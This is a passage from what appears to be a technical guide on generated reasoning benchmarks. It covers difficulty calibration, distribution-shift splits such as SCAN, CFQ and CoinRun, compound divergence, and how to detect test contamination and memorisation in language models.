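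According to the formula, a model with higher ability should do better on every item as long as discrimination is positive, so two models should never change places as the problems get harder. But in ZebraLogic, R1 beat o1 in the two groups with smaller search spaces and lost to it in the other two, by 14 percentage points in the hardest group. Lin and colleagues took the best of three runs for o1, which may account for some of its lead. If the reversal is real, a single ability score for each model can't describe their performance, and the benchmark's author should report results for each difficulty level.

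### Calibrating a generator

The following procedure turns a generator's settings into levels with a known measured difficulty.

1. Remove other causes of failure first. Test the instances, keys and checker at the highest settings as well as the lowest, because an error that becomes more common at larger sizes looks exactly like difficulty.
2. Choose several models, from weak to strong, and add a program that guesses at random or always gives the most common answer. A single strong model may solve everything at the easy end, and a single weak one may fail everything at the hard end, so neither can show the order of all the levels.
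3. Vary one parameter at a time. With the apple boxes, that means fixing k and b and raising only m, then returning m to its starting value and raising k. The hard setting for multiplying polynomials in Reasoning Gym increases the number of polynomials, their terms and the size of the coefficients together, so nobody can tell which of them caused a drop. Afterwards, test a few combinations, because two changes that are harmless separately may be hard together.
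4. Plot accuracy against each parameter, with a separate line for each model. Use enough values to find a peak in the middle. With 25 attempts and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about ±20 percentage points, and with ten it is about ±31, so small bumps in the line mean little. Include the stylistic parameters, whose lines should be flat.
5. Calculate how many tokens the shortest correct answer needs and compare that with the limit, leaving room for reasoning. Record how many replies the limit cuts off. If there are more than a few, raise the limit and run the test again. Keep replies in the wrong format in the count as well. Shojaee and colleagues filtered them out before analysis, which can change the accuracy if models break the format more often on large puzzles.
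6. For tasks with many steps, record the position of the first error and calculate the success rate that a constant error rate would produce. If the measured curve follows the calculated one, the parameter is mainly testing endurance. To test something else, the author can ask for a shorter answer, such as the position after a given move, or keep the solution length fixed while changing the search space.
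7. Define the levels by results. For example, level 1 could be the settings at which a named group of models scores about 90%, level 2 those at which it scores about 70%, and so on down to 10%. Publish the parameter values, the models, the number of attempts and the token limit with the levels.
8. Recalibrate when new models arrive, and keep some of the old settings in every round so that the results stay comparable. If all current models score near 100% at the top level, add harder levels above it and leave the old ones unchanged.

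The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the thresholds where they failed, such as 20 solver conflicts or eight disks, don't show where the models of late 2026 fail. An author who reuses ZebraLogic's groups or Apple's puzzle sizes has to measure their difficulty again. The order of the levels may also change if newer models have trained on one kind of puzzle but not another.

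## Splitting training from test by a chosen difference

The author of a generator can decide how the test problems differ from the training problems. Any difference between the two is a *distribution shift*. A generator can shift one feature, such as the size of the numbers, and leave the rest alone. The possible splits run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| What is new in the test | Example | What the model has to do |
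|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Fresh apple-box problems from the same ranges | Handle new cases of a familiar problem |
| Wording | "Crates" and "discards" instead of "boxes" and "throws away" | Recognise the same problem in other words |
| Parameter values | More boxes than in any training problem | Apply the method to unfamiliar numbers |
| Combinations of familiar parts | "Jump twice", after training on "jump" and "walk twice" | Put known parts together in a new way |
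| Length or depth | Four deliveries, after training on one or two | Repeat or nest known steps more often |
| Templates | The text gives the total number of apples instead of the number per box | Find a different calculation in a familiar setting |
| Task families | Sudoku, after training on arithmetic | Carry skills over to another kind of task |

The order is only a guide. Lake and Baroni also ran their "jump" test on another SCAN command, "turn left". The best network got 90.3% of the new combinations right, against 1.2% for "jump". The networks had seen the turning action in many contexts, because left turns are also part of the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", but they had seen the jumping action only as the answer to "jump".

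### Three splits of the apple-box problems

If a model trains on problems with 5 to 12 boxes and is tested on 13 to 20, every test value is larger than any it saw in training. To avoid this, the benchmark's author can withhold the middle of the range instead, training on 5 to 8 and 17 to 20 boxes and testing on 9 to 16. The training and test sets then each have 288 numerical variants and an average answer of 60. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) does something similar with pairs of numbers below 128, withholding the pairs in which both numbers lie between 32 and 95.

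For a test of new combinations, the author can withhold some pairings of boxes and damaged boxes:

| Number of boxes | Damaged boxes in training | Damaged boxes in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 5–8 | 2, 3 or 4 | 1 |
| 9–12 | 1, 3 or 4 | 2 |
| 13–16 | 1, 2 or 4 | 3 |
| 17–20 | 1, 2 or 3 | 4 |

This gives 432 training variants and 144 test variants. Each number of boxes makes up the same share of the training and test sets, and so does each number of damaged boxes. The average answer is again 60. Every number of surviving boxes in the test set also occurs in training, so only the subtraction is new.

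A simpler rule, such as training on problems in which m + b is even and testing on those in which it is odd, would spoil this. The parts would still be equally frequent in both sets, but the number of surviving boxes would always be even in training and odd in the test, so the multiplication step in the test would also contain new numbers. Comparing the intermediate results of the two sets, as well as their parameters, is therefore worthwhile.

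To test longer problems, the author can use one or two delivery trucks in training and three or four in the test. If each truck damages 1 to 4 boxes, four trucks may damage 16, which is more than some problems contain. The generator can instead draw the total damage first, say from 4 to 8 boxes, and divide it among the trucks, with m ranging from 9 to 20 so that at least one box survives. The totals and answers then have the same distribution in training and test, and only the number of steps changes.

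### New seeds and the size of the training set

A test on new seeds is easy if the training set covers the space of problems well. *Arithmetic with Language Models* points out that after a random split, most test problems lie close to some training problem, and a model can interpolate between training problems. But a random split can still be hard if the training set covers too little of the space. When Lake and Baroni trained their network on a random 1% of the SCAN commands, it got about 5% of the rest right. With 2% it got about 54% right, and with 4% about 93%.

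Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. Each seed produces one level. They trained agents for the same number of steps on sets of different sizes, and trained one more on an unlimited supply, in which it met about two million levels. These are the results for their stronger network:

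| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The unlimited agent serves as a control. It trained on levels from the same distribution as the test levels, but never on the test levels themselves, and its 98.3% result shows that they aren't unusually hard. The agent trained on 100 levels therefore failed because it overfit to those levels and didn't learn enough about the game in general. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses an agent trained on unlimited levels as its "gold standard" when comparing training methods.

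The number of training levels needed depends on the game and the network. After training on 1,000 CoinRun levels, an older, smaller network solved only 72.5% of new levels. In a maze game from the same paper, the gap between training and test performance was still about 12 points with 16,000 training mazes and disappeared with 128,000.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the method to 16 games, called Procgen, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 to close the gap between training and test performance. Since repeating the whole experiment takes a lot of computation, they recommend training on 500 levels and testing on the full distribution. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, as in many older game benchmarks. The agents became competent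 at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. A later competition, described in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), added four games that the organisers had withheld, so it also tested agents on new task families.

These agents date from 2018 to 2020 and learned each game from scratch, so the level counts don't carry over to language models. A benchmark author can still use the same procedure, which is to train models on sets of increasing size, plot their accuracy on new instances, and compare it with the accuracy of a model trained on an unlimited supply.

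### Larger numbers and more numbers

The DeepMind Mathematics Dataset has *interpolation* tests, which use the same settings as training, and *extrapolation* tests, each of which goes beyond those settings in one direction. For each type of question, Saxton and colleagues generated two million training questions and an interpolation test designed to share at most 2% of its questions with the training set.

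The models extrapolated much better in some directions than in others. They could add, subtract and round larger numbers than they had seen in training, and compare more numbers, but they failed completely at adding together more numbers than in training. Reporting a single extrapolation score would hide this difference.

The Transformer's two averages, 76% for interpolation and 50% for extrapolation, also cover different sets of questions. Every type of question has an interpolation test, but only some have an extrapolation test. The 26-point difference therefore depends partly on which types have an extrapolation test, so it is better to compare interpolation and extrapolation scores for the same type of question.

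A good interpolation score also doesn't show that a model has learned the general method. Training included sums of up to ten random whole numbers, and the models could add long lists of large numbers. But when Saxton and colleagues asked for 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, the models answered 6. The sum's length was well within the training range, but a random generator would almost never produce seven ones in a row.

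### New combinations and the history of SCAN

The 1.2% score on "jump" became a standard example of what neural networks couldn't do. Lake and Baroni also tested whether the networks had seen too little evidence that "jump" behaves like "walk". When they added 8 different combinations with "jump" to the training set, the best network got 38.3% of the others right. With 16 it got 77.8% right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The network could generalise, but it needed far more examples than a person would.

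Later work suggests even more strongly that the original score was a product of the test's design. SCAN has only four verbs of this kind, so models had to learn how verbs combine from just "walk", "run" and "look". *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment that added more verbs to SCAN, after which Transformers became almost perfect on the "jump" test. The paper also found that COGS, a benchmark for translating sentences into logical formulas, had made Transformers look worse than they are because its training set had too little variety in the structure being tested. It doesn't claim that enough variety would bring Transformers up to human level.

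Success on SCAN can be just as misleading. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) had already argued that the benchmark doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation, partly because the actions in an answer hardly depend on one another, unlike the words in a sentence. A simple model can therefore do well by translating each command piece by piece.

Researchers have since come close to perfect scores on SCAN and similar benchmarks. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that many of the methods need extra generated training data or a special network design that may not work elsewhere. Language models have reached such scores without either. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) reports that one model scored 99.7% with least-to-most prompting but only 16.7% with an ordinary prompt, so the low score was due to the prompt.

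### Length and depth

SCAN's length split limits training to answers of up to 22 actions, but it also tests whether a model can handle a pattern missing from training. "Jump around left thrice" takes 24 actions by itself, so no training command has the form "around left thrice" or "around right thrice" with any of the four verbs. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) found that commands with this pattern make up about 80% of the test. A model may fail because the answers are long or because it has never seen the pattern. To separate the two causes, the paper adds splits whose training sets include more examples of the pattern.

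Lake and Baroni also tested whether the networks failed because they stopped too early. Forcing each answer to have the correct length raised the best network's score from 20.8% to 60.2%. Stopping early explained much of the failure, but even with the correct length, accuracy fell from 96% on answers of 24 actions to 23% on answers of 48.

Later results on length are mixed. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) says that models still can't reliably handle problems many times longer than those in training, even after careful tuning. In its Sudoku experiments, the model reasons in segments and summarises as it goes, so the total reasoning can be orders of magnitude longer than in training while each segment stays about the same length. The paper treats this as a much easier kind of generalisation. An author who tests length should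 therefore record both the length of the whole solution and the length of text the model must handle at once.

The shape of the problems can also affect whether writing out reasoning helps a model generalise to longer proofs. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) generated more than 23 million logical statements with proofs, trained models on those with short proofs, and tested them on those that need longer ones. Models that wrote out their reasoning generalised well on broad, shallow sets of problems, but on narrow, deep sets they did worse than models that answered directly.

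### Measuring how new the combinations are

Withholding one verb or one pairing tests only the combinations that the benchmark's author happened to pick. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduces a measure that covers all combinations. It calls the basic parts of a problem *atoms* and the ways of combining them *compounds*. A good split keeps each atom about equally frequent in training and test, while making the frequencies of the compounds differ as much as possible.

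To compare two distributions, they use the *Chernoff coefficient*. If item i makes up a share p<sub>i</sub> of the training set and q<sub>i</sub> of the test, the coefficient is

C<sub>α</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub><sup>α</sup> q<sub>i</sub><sup>1−α</sup>.

It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The two divergences are

atom divergence = 1 − C<sub>0.5</sub>, calculated over the atoms,

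compound divergence = 1 − C<sub>0.1</sub>, calculated over the compounds.

A small case shows how this works. Take questions that combine one of two forms ("Who …?" or "Did …?") with one of two verbs ("direct" or "produce"), and compare two possible training sets with the same test:

| Compound | Training set 1 | Training set 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who directed …?" | 50% | 49% | 0% |
| "Did … produce …?" | 50% | 49% | 0% |
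| "Who produced …?" | 0% | 1% | 50% |
| "Did … direct …?" | 0% | 1% | 50% |

In all three columns, half the questions use each form and half use each verb. The atom divergence is therefore 0 for both training sets. With training set 1, every term of the compound sum contains a zero, so C<sub>0.1</sub> is 0 and the compound divergence is 1. With training set 2, two terms remain:

C<sub>0.1</sub> = 2 × 0.01<sup>0.1</sup> × 0.5<sup>0.9</sup> ≈ 2 × 0.631 × 0.536 ≈ 0.68.

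The compound divergence drops to 0.32, although only 2% of the training questions changed. With α = 0.5, it would still be 0.86. Keysers and colleagues chose α = 0.1 for compounds because whether a model has seen a combination at all matters more than how often it has seen it.

They applied the measure to Compositional Freebase Questions, or CFQ, a set of 239,357 generated questions such as "Did [Dianna Rhodes]'s spouse produce [Soldier Blue]?". The model has to translate each question into a database query. The atoms are the generator's 443 rules, and the compounds are the ways a question combines them. The generator records every rule it applies, so a program can count both exactly.

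To build a split, the program starts with empty training and test sets and adds one question at a time, choosing the question that brings both divergences closest to their targets. It sometimes removes questions to avoid getting stuck. A *maximum compound divergence* split has the highest compound divergence the program can reach while keeping atom divergence at or below about 0.02. On CFQ, the compound divergence reached was about 0.7.

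The three networks in the paper, including a Transformer, got 97 to 99% right on random splits of CFQ and 15 to 19% on these splits. Across many splits, compound divergence explained 81 to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while the ratio of lengths in training and test explained 11 to 22%. The splits aren't entirely free of other shifts, because the test questions still have somewhat longer answers on average than the training questions.

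These networks were trained only on CFQ, and their scores are now out of date. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* lists CFQ among the benchmarks on which specialised methods score close to perfect. Researchers still use the splits, for instance in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), which compares reinforcement learning with training on worked answers.

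Keysers and colleagues advise tuning a model's settings on a random split, because tuning on problems like those in the test reveals what the shift will be. This advice applies to generators other than CFQ. Their definition of a good split is one of several possible. *COGS* (2020) requires test combinations that never occur in training but doesn't require the parts to be equally frequent in training and test. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) compared several benchmarks of this kind and found that they rank models differently, so a score on one of them doesn't establish a general ability to combine parts.

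### Harder problems, joined skills and new methods

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, use 40 mathematics templates to build splits of three types:

- *Exploratory* splits use the same template at higher complexity. A model might train on counting rectangles in an octagon and take a test on a 12-sided polygon.
- *Compositional* splits train two skills separately and test problems that need both.
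- *Transformative* splits use test problems that resemble the training problems but defeat the usual method. In training, the model can solve cubic equations by trying a list of fractions. That fails on x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, which becomes a quadratic after a clever substitution.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each type of split. In the exploratory splits, training used only complexity levels 1 and 2. On logic-grid puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at those levels and by 53 on harder puzzles, so most of the gain carried over. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. When finding the greatest common factor of two numbers, the model got only 3% right at level 5 both before and after training on levels 1 to 4.

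In the compositional splits, the model learned the separate skills, sometimes very well. Its accuracy on one geometry skill rose nearly 70 points from 13%. But it gained 6 points or less on most problems that combined two skills. It gained 7.5 and 15 points on two other pairs, though these gains shrank when Sun and colleagues replaced one of the skills with a related one.

In the transformative splits, accuracy on the new problems stayed near zero in most cases. On one task, finding the rank of a matrix, training raised accuracy on the familiar problems by 56 percentage points but lowered it on the new ones by 30 points, from 70%. Sun and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens familiar strategies without producing new ones.

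That conclusion is broader than the evidence. The model was small even for 2025, and it trained on few problems. It's also hard to ensure that a combined problem needs only the trained skills. In one example, training covers common factors of whole numbers and the real roots of polynomials, and the test asks for the greatest common factor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so a model that had mastered both skills could find every real root of both polynomials and still miss it. An author can catch such gaps by writing out a solution to each test problem and checking that every step appears somewhere in training.

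### Training at one difficulty and testing at another

OMEGA's exploratory splits use the generator's settings to define difficulty. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty instead. They applied item response theory to the answers of more than 4,000 models to estimate the difficulty of each question in six existing sets, then divided each set by difficulty into ten equal groups. They further trained seven open models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

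Training helped most on questions about as difficult as the training questions. The gains shrank as the gap in difficulty widened in either direction, and some models scored lower than before training. Models trained on hard questions often did no better on easy ones, and sometimes did worse. A benchmark should therefore include easy problems even when its author mainly cares about hard ones.

Earlier studies had reported that training on easy questions works almost as well as training on hard ones. Kordi and colleagues suggest that those studies missed the effect because they sorted questions into two or three broad groups and used human ratings of difficulty, which were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for models.

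The training sets in this experiment were tiny, however. GSM8K had 1,319 questions, or about 132 per group, and the smallest dataset had about 76 per group. The hardest groups may also contain more questions with wrong answer keys, since almost every model is marked wrong on those, and training on them would teach mistakes. With a generator, researchers could repeat the experiment using thousands of problems per level and verified keys. OMEGA's result on logic puzzles suggests that the gains would sometimes extend much further.

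### Separating novelty from difficulty

In most of these experiments the shifted problems are also harder. A model trained on problems with 5 to 12 apple boxes may fail on 13 to 20 because it can't apply the method to new numbers, or because 9 × 17 is harder than 9 × 7 regardless of training. *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023) uses easy sums to stand for familiar ones and hard sums to stand for unfamiliar ones, because the researchers couldn't know which sums ChatGPT had seen. This design can't show whether a drop in accuracy comes from difficulty or unfamiliarity.

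The easiest remedy is to choose a shift that doesn't change difficulty, as the middle-range and pairing splits of the apple problems are meant to do. Saxton and colleagues used a similar control within their training range. Their Transformer scored 90% or more on questions with only addition and subtraction and on questions with only multiplication and division, but about 50% on questions that mixed all four operations with brackets. The answers were equally large in all three groups, so their size can't explain the drop. But equal averages don't guarantee equal difficulty, so the benchmark's author still has to measure difficulty.

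If the two sides do differ in difficulty, the author can compare problems of matched difficulty. Suppose reference models sort the apple problems into easy and hard ones, and a model that trained on the familiar range gets these results:

| | Familiar range | New range |
|---|---|---|
| Share of easy problems | 80% | 40% |
| Accuracy on easy problems | 95% | 90% |
| Accuracy on hard problems | 70% | 60% |
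| Overall accuracy | 90% | 72% |

The overall drop is 18 points. If the new range had the same mix of difficulty as the familiar one, the model would score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. The drop at matched difficulty is therefore 6 points, and the other 12 come from the larger share of hard problems. The reference models must have trained on both ranges. Otherwise they too would score lower on the new range because it is new, and the adjustment would remove part of the effect it is meant to measure.

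Image-recognition models pretrained on broad data had seemed especially robust on images unlike those in the main training set. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) weighted these images to match the difficulty of the familiar ones, and the advantage shrank.

The other control is a model that trains on the test distribution, like the CoinRun agent with unlimited levels. Suppose model A trains on problems with 5 to 12 boxes and gets 95% of new problems in that range right, but only 70% of problems with 13 to 20 boxes. Model B has the same design and amount of training, but it trains on 5 to 20 boxes and gets 85% right on the same test of 13 to 20. About 10 points of A's 25-point drop come from the larger problems being harder even for a model trained on them, and the other 15 come from A not having trained on that range. If both models scored close to zero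 on the larger problems, the test couldn't measure generalisation, because a model with this design and amount of training couldn't solve them even after training on that range.

### When the training data are unknown

All these splits are exact only if the evaluator knows everything the model trained on. Lake and Baroni trained their networks from random weights on SCAN alone, so "jump twice" was certainly new to the networks. A language model is trained on a large part of the web, and its developer usually doesn't publish the full training data. That data contains "jump" and "twice" many times, so the model already treats "jump" as a verb like "walk" before it is given any SCAN commands, and the "jump" split no longer tests what it was designed to test.

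Further training a model on a known set doesn't guarantee that the test material is new to it. OMEGA's training sets contain no problems on common factors of polynomials, but textbooks in Qwen's earlier training data may well have covered them. Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out earlier exposure to their test questions either.

Some researchers try to remove the effect of earlier exposure by replacing familiar words with invented ones. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* found that this sharply lowered the accuracy of models with general training but not of models that had learned only from the benchmark. *Exploring Continual Learning of Compositional Generalization in NLI* (2024) made similar replacements, such as "blicke" for "manage", in a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and its results didn't change. A drop after such a change suggests that the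 model had relied on what it knew about the original words, but strange words may also be harder to process. A stable score shows only that those particular words didn't matter, since the model may still have practised the same type of problem.

*Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) also tested its models on a random split to gauge how much they might have seen before. The models did much better on that split than on the withheld combinations. This shows that the withheld combinations were hard for the models, but not whether the models had seen them before.

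Testing a model before and after training it on a known set supports a firmer claim, because the change in its score is the effect of that set, whatever the model had read earlier. Sun et al. and Kordi et al. report their results this way, and ArgGYM and Reasoning Gym report similar comparisons on levels and tasks left out of training. An evaluator can't make this comparison for a finished commercial model. The evaluator can state how the test differs from a public training set or from the generator's default settings, but can only assume that the problems were new to the model.

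## Keeping test problems out of training data

*Leakage* is any route by which test problems, or near copies of them, enter training. Ruth's apple-box problem could leak in four ways:

| What entered training | Example | Does a new seed prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The same instance | Ruth's problem, word for word | Yes, if the generator can produce enough different texts |
| The same numbers in other words | Omar packs 12 crates of 6 pears, and the truck crushes 3 crates | Only if there are enough different sets of numbers |
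| The same template | Apple-box problems with other numbers | No |
| The generator itself | Practice on all its templates, with the checker's verdict as the reward | No |

Generated benchmarks often come with a claim that covers all four. Lacombe and colleagues call Reasoning Core "immune to benchmark contamination" because every instance is new. Stojanovski and colleagues write that generation "eliminates memorization concerns" because no two instances are identical. *BeyondBench* calls contamination "provably negligible", but only for exact instances. Even this narrower claim depends on how many different problems the generator can produce.

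### How often a new problem is an old one

Suppose a generator can produce N equally likely problems, and a model has trained on T of them, drawn independently. One draw misses a given test problem with probability 1 − 1/N, and all T draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)<sup>T</sup>. The chance that the problem appeared at least once in training is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/N)<sup>T</sup>.

The apple-box template has 11,520 texts but only 576 sets of numbers:

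| Training draws (T) | Same text (N = 11,520) | Same numbers (N = 576) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9% | 16.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 82.4% |
| 10,000 | 58.0% | over 99.9% |

After 1,000 draws, a search for exact copies would flag about 8% of the test problems but miss another 74% that appeared in training with a different name. About 99% of test problems end in a multiplication that also occurred in training, because different subtractions can give the same result. For example, 12 − 3 and 11 − 2 both leave 9 boxes.

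When N is much larger than T, the formula is close to T/N, so N must be about 100 times T to keep the overlap below 1%. *BeyondBench* uses the same reasoning. It estimates that each task has more than 10<sup>15</sup> problems and that any training set contains fewer than 10<sup>12</sup> of them, which gives a chance of overlap below 0.1%.

The division is correct, but the first number is doubtful because it counts combinations of parameters and seeds, and different seeds can produce the same problem. The apple-box template has only 576 sets of numbers, even if the program accepts 64-bit seeds, of which there are about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>. For satisfiability problems, the paper's own example gives a figure of only "more than 10<sup>12</sup>" instances. If N and T were both 10<sup>12</sup>, the chance of an overlap would be 63%.

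The count also includes Sudoku puzzles that are identical except for relabeled digits. One puzzle has up to 362,880 such versions, all requiring the same deductions. An author should therefore count problems as one if they differ only in names, labels or other details that don't change how they are solved.

The formula assumes that the training and test sets use independent random seeds, which isn't always true. Programmers tend to pick the same few seeds, such as 42, so a developer and an evaluator may draw the same problems no matter how many the generator can produce.

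### Signs that a model has seen the test

The first route matters most for frozen sets, the fixed samples that authors publish, because these end up online. Even one copy in the training data may be enough to affect a model. In controlled training runs, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that including the MATH test set once made models predict its text better than any amount of clean training was estimated to allow.

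Some models can recite much of a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models, which had only been through the first stage of training, a few solved examples and a question, and let them keep writing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced other questions from the same test, with their answers. Across all its replies, it reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test set, compared with 0.8 to 5.1% for the other three models. When the researchers marked every recited question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last. This correction is harsh, since ERNIE could probably have solved some of those questions anyway.

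A model may have been trained on a test it doesn't recite, because the recitation test counts only complete matches of question and answer and so misses reworded copies. *LogitTrace* (2025) calls the effect of reworded, translated or restructured copies *implicit contamination*, and notes that it can persist without any verbatim overlap. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) cite a 2023 experiment in which training on rephrased test questions raised a fairly small model to GPT-4's level. Filters that look for shared strings of words didn't catch the rephrased questions.

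Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used a gentler test on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH. They showed models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue:

| | Completed the problem exactly | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B on MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a newer benchmark | 0.0% | 2.0% |

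Both comparisons are necessary because models can sometimes guess the end of a question. With 80% of the text visible, Llama completed 17.8% of the MATH-500 problems. But guessing can't explain the gap between the two models with 60% of the text visible, and Qwen's failure on the newer problems shows that it isn't just better at finishing questions.

Wu and colleagues investigated why reinforcement learning improved Qwen's MATH-500 score even when the rewards were random, while Llama gained little or nothing. They suspected that training was helping Qwen retrieve answers it had memorised. To test this on problems Qwen couldn't have memorised, they wrote a generator called RandomCalculation. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions of 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700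 ten-step problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gains, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance.

This is good evidence that the earlier gains depended on something particular to MATH-500, and the recitation results make memorization the most likely explanation. But RandomCalculation also differs from MATH-500 in that its problems are pure arithmetic with long decimal answers. Exact matches were so rare that Wu and colleagues gave partial rewards for close answers. They also found that much of Qwen's apparent gain on MATH-500 came from learning the answer format. New problems built from MATH's own templates would have been a closer control.

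### Memorising and learning together

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights." Then Ann is a knight and Ben is a knave. If Ben instead says "At least one of us is a knave," Ann is the knave and Ben is the knight. A model that repeats the answer it memorized for the first puzzle will get the second one wrong.

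Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, turned this into a measurement. Their generator changes one statement, or part of one, and makes sure that the new puzzle has a different solution. The *memorisation score* is

accuracy × (1 − consistency),

where consistency is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and 40 of those 90 in their changed form, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 40/90) = 0.5.

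The researchers trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles for each number of people. Memorisation scores reached about 50% on the eight-person training puzzles. The score counts every failure after a change as memorisation, even if the changed puzzle is simply harder or more unusual. When the researchers changed the rules so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, Llama's accuracy fell to almost zero and its memorisation score rose to about 80%. They suggest that the model kept treating knights as honest. It's safer to compare scores on training puzzles with scores on new ones, and in this study they were generally higher on the training puzzles.

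The models also learned to solve new puzzles. Before training, GPT-4o-mini solved almost none of the eight-person puzzles. After training on 10,000 of them with answers but no worked solutions, it solved 52% of new ones. There are about 10<sup>24</sup> possible eight-person puzzles, so very few of the new ones can have been repeats. Two-person puzzles have so few possible combinations that the researchers used only 200 for training. When there are many possible puzzles, testing on new ones therefore removes the benefit of remembering answers, but not the benefit of having practised the same kind of puzzle.

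### The gap on regenerated MATH problems

Researchers can apply the same idea to an existing benchmark by changing the numbers in its problems and measuring how much accuracy falls. Srivastava, Annarose M B and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 MATH test problems as programs, choosing those that at least one of their models could solve. They generated three new versions of each and counted a problem as solved only if the model got the original and all three versions right. The *reasoning gap*, the percentage by which this stricter accuracy falls below accuracy on the originals, ranged from 58.35% to 80.31%.

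GPT-4 had the smallest gap. It solved 1,299 of the original problems but only 541 under the stricter rule, which required solving every version. Of those 541, 239 couldn't be varied, so all their versions were the same. Of the other 1,060 problems it originally solved, GPT-4 solved every version of 302, or 28%.

Some of the gap that Srivastava and colleagues describe as a measure of memorisation would appear even without memorisation. A model with an independent 80% chance of solving each version would solve all four only 41% of the time, a gap of 49% relative to 80%. Its gap would be 20% with one new version and 36% with two. The measured gap was already close to its final value with one new version, so chance failures over repeated attempts can't explain most of it.

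The new versions may also have been harder or faulty. One original problem has a spinner with four sections labelled 2, 3, 4 and 5. The program that generates the new versions can use five-digit labels, and it can add extra labels while the text still says "four equal sections". GPT-4 replied that none of the three new versions had a solution. Srivastava and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4's original answer was spurious, but a contradiction in the question could have produced the same reply. They acknowledge that some numbers were unreasonably large, and they expect smaller gaps with prompts that let models reason step by step.

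If a model scores lower on regenerated problems than on the originals, the originals may have leaked into its training data, as Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected with GSM8K. But the benchmark author first has to check that the new problems are sound and no harder than the old ones.

### Separating solution templates

Changing a problem's numbers doesn't change its template. *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also separated training problems from test problems by template. Its generator, iGSM, creates school-style problems from random networks of quantities, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom of each school. The program also writes out a solution, then turns it into a *solution template* by replacing all the numbers with 0, renaming the variables in order of appearance, and replacing each quantity with its type. Two problems share a template if they need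 the same steps in the same order, whatever their numbers and wording.

The program then calculates a *hash* of the template, a number that depends only on its text, and divides the hash by 23. If the remainder is below 17, the problem can go into training; otherwise, it can only go into the test. This puts about 74% of templates on the training side. Anyone can check which side a problem belongs on without a stored list of templates.

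The method works because iGSM has so many templates, at least 7 billion among 15-step problems and 90 trillion among 21-step problems in the harder version. The apple-box problems share one template, so the rule would put them all on the same side of the split between training and test. Ye and colleagues trained a small language model from random weights on iGSM alone, so they could be certain no test template had appeared in training. The model still solved 99% of new problems of familiar lengths, which it couldn't have done by recalling templates.

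Problems with different hashes can still be very similar. Two solutions that differ by a single addition have different templates, so one may end up in the training set and the other in the test set. The split prevents the exact structure of a solution from appearing in both sets, but testing a model on larger differences requires a split designed to create them.

### Training on the generator itself

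Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on new problems from ArgGYM's own generator, using seeds that didn't overlap with those of any evaluation set. The model's success rate rose from 20.4% to 53.3% on 1,440 held-out problems and from 20.8% to 52.7% on the published frozen set. The gains were similar, so memorization of the frozen problems can't be the cause.

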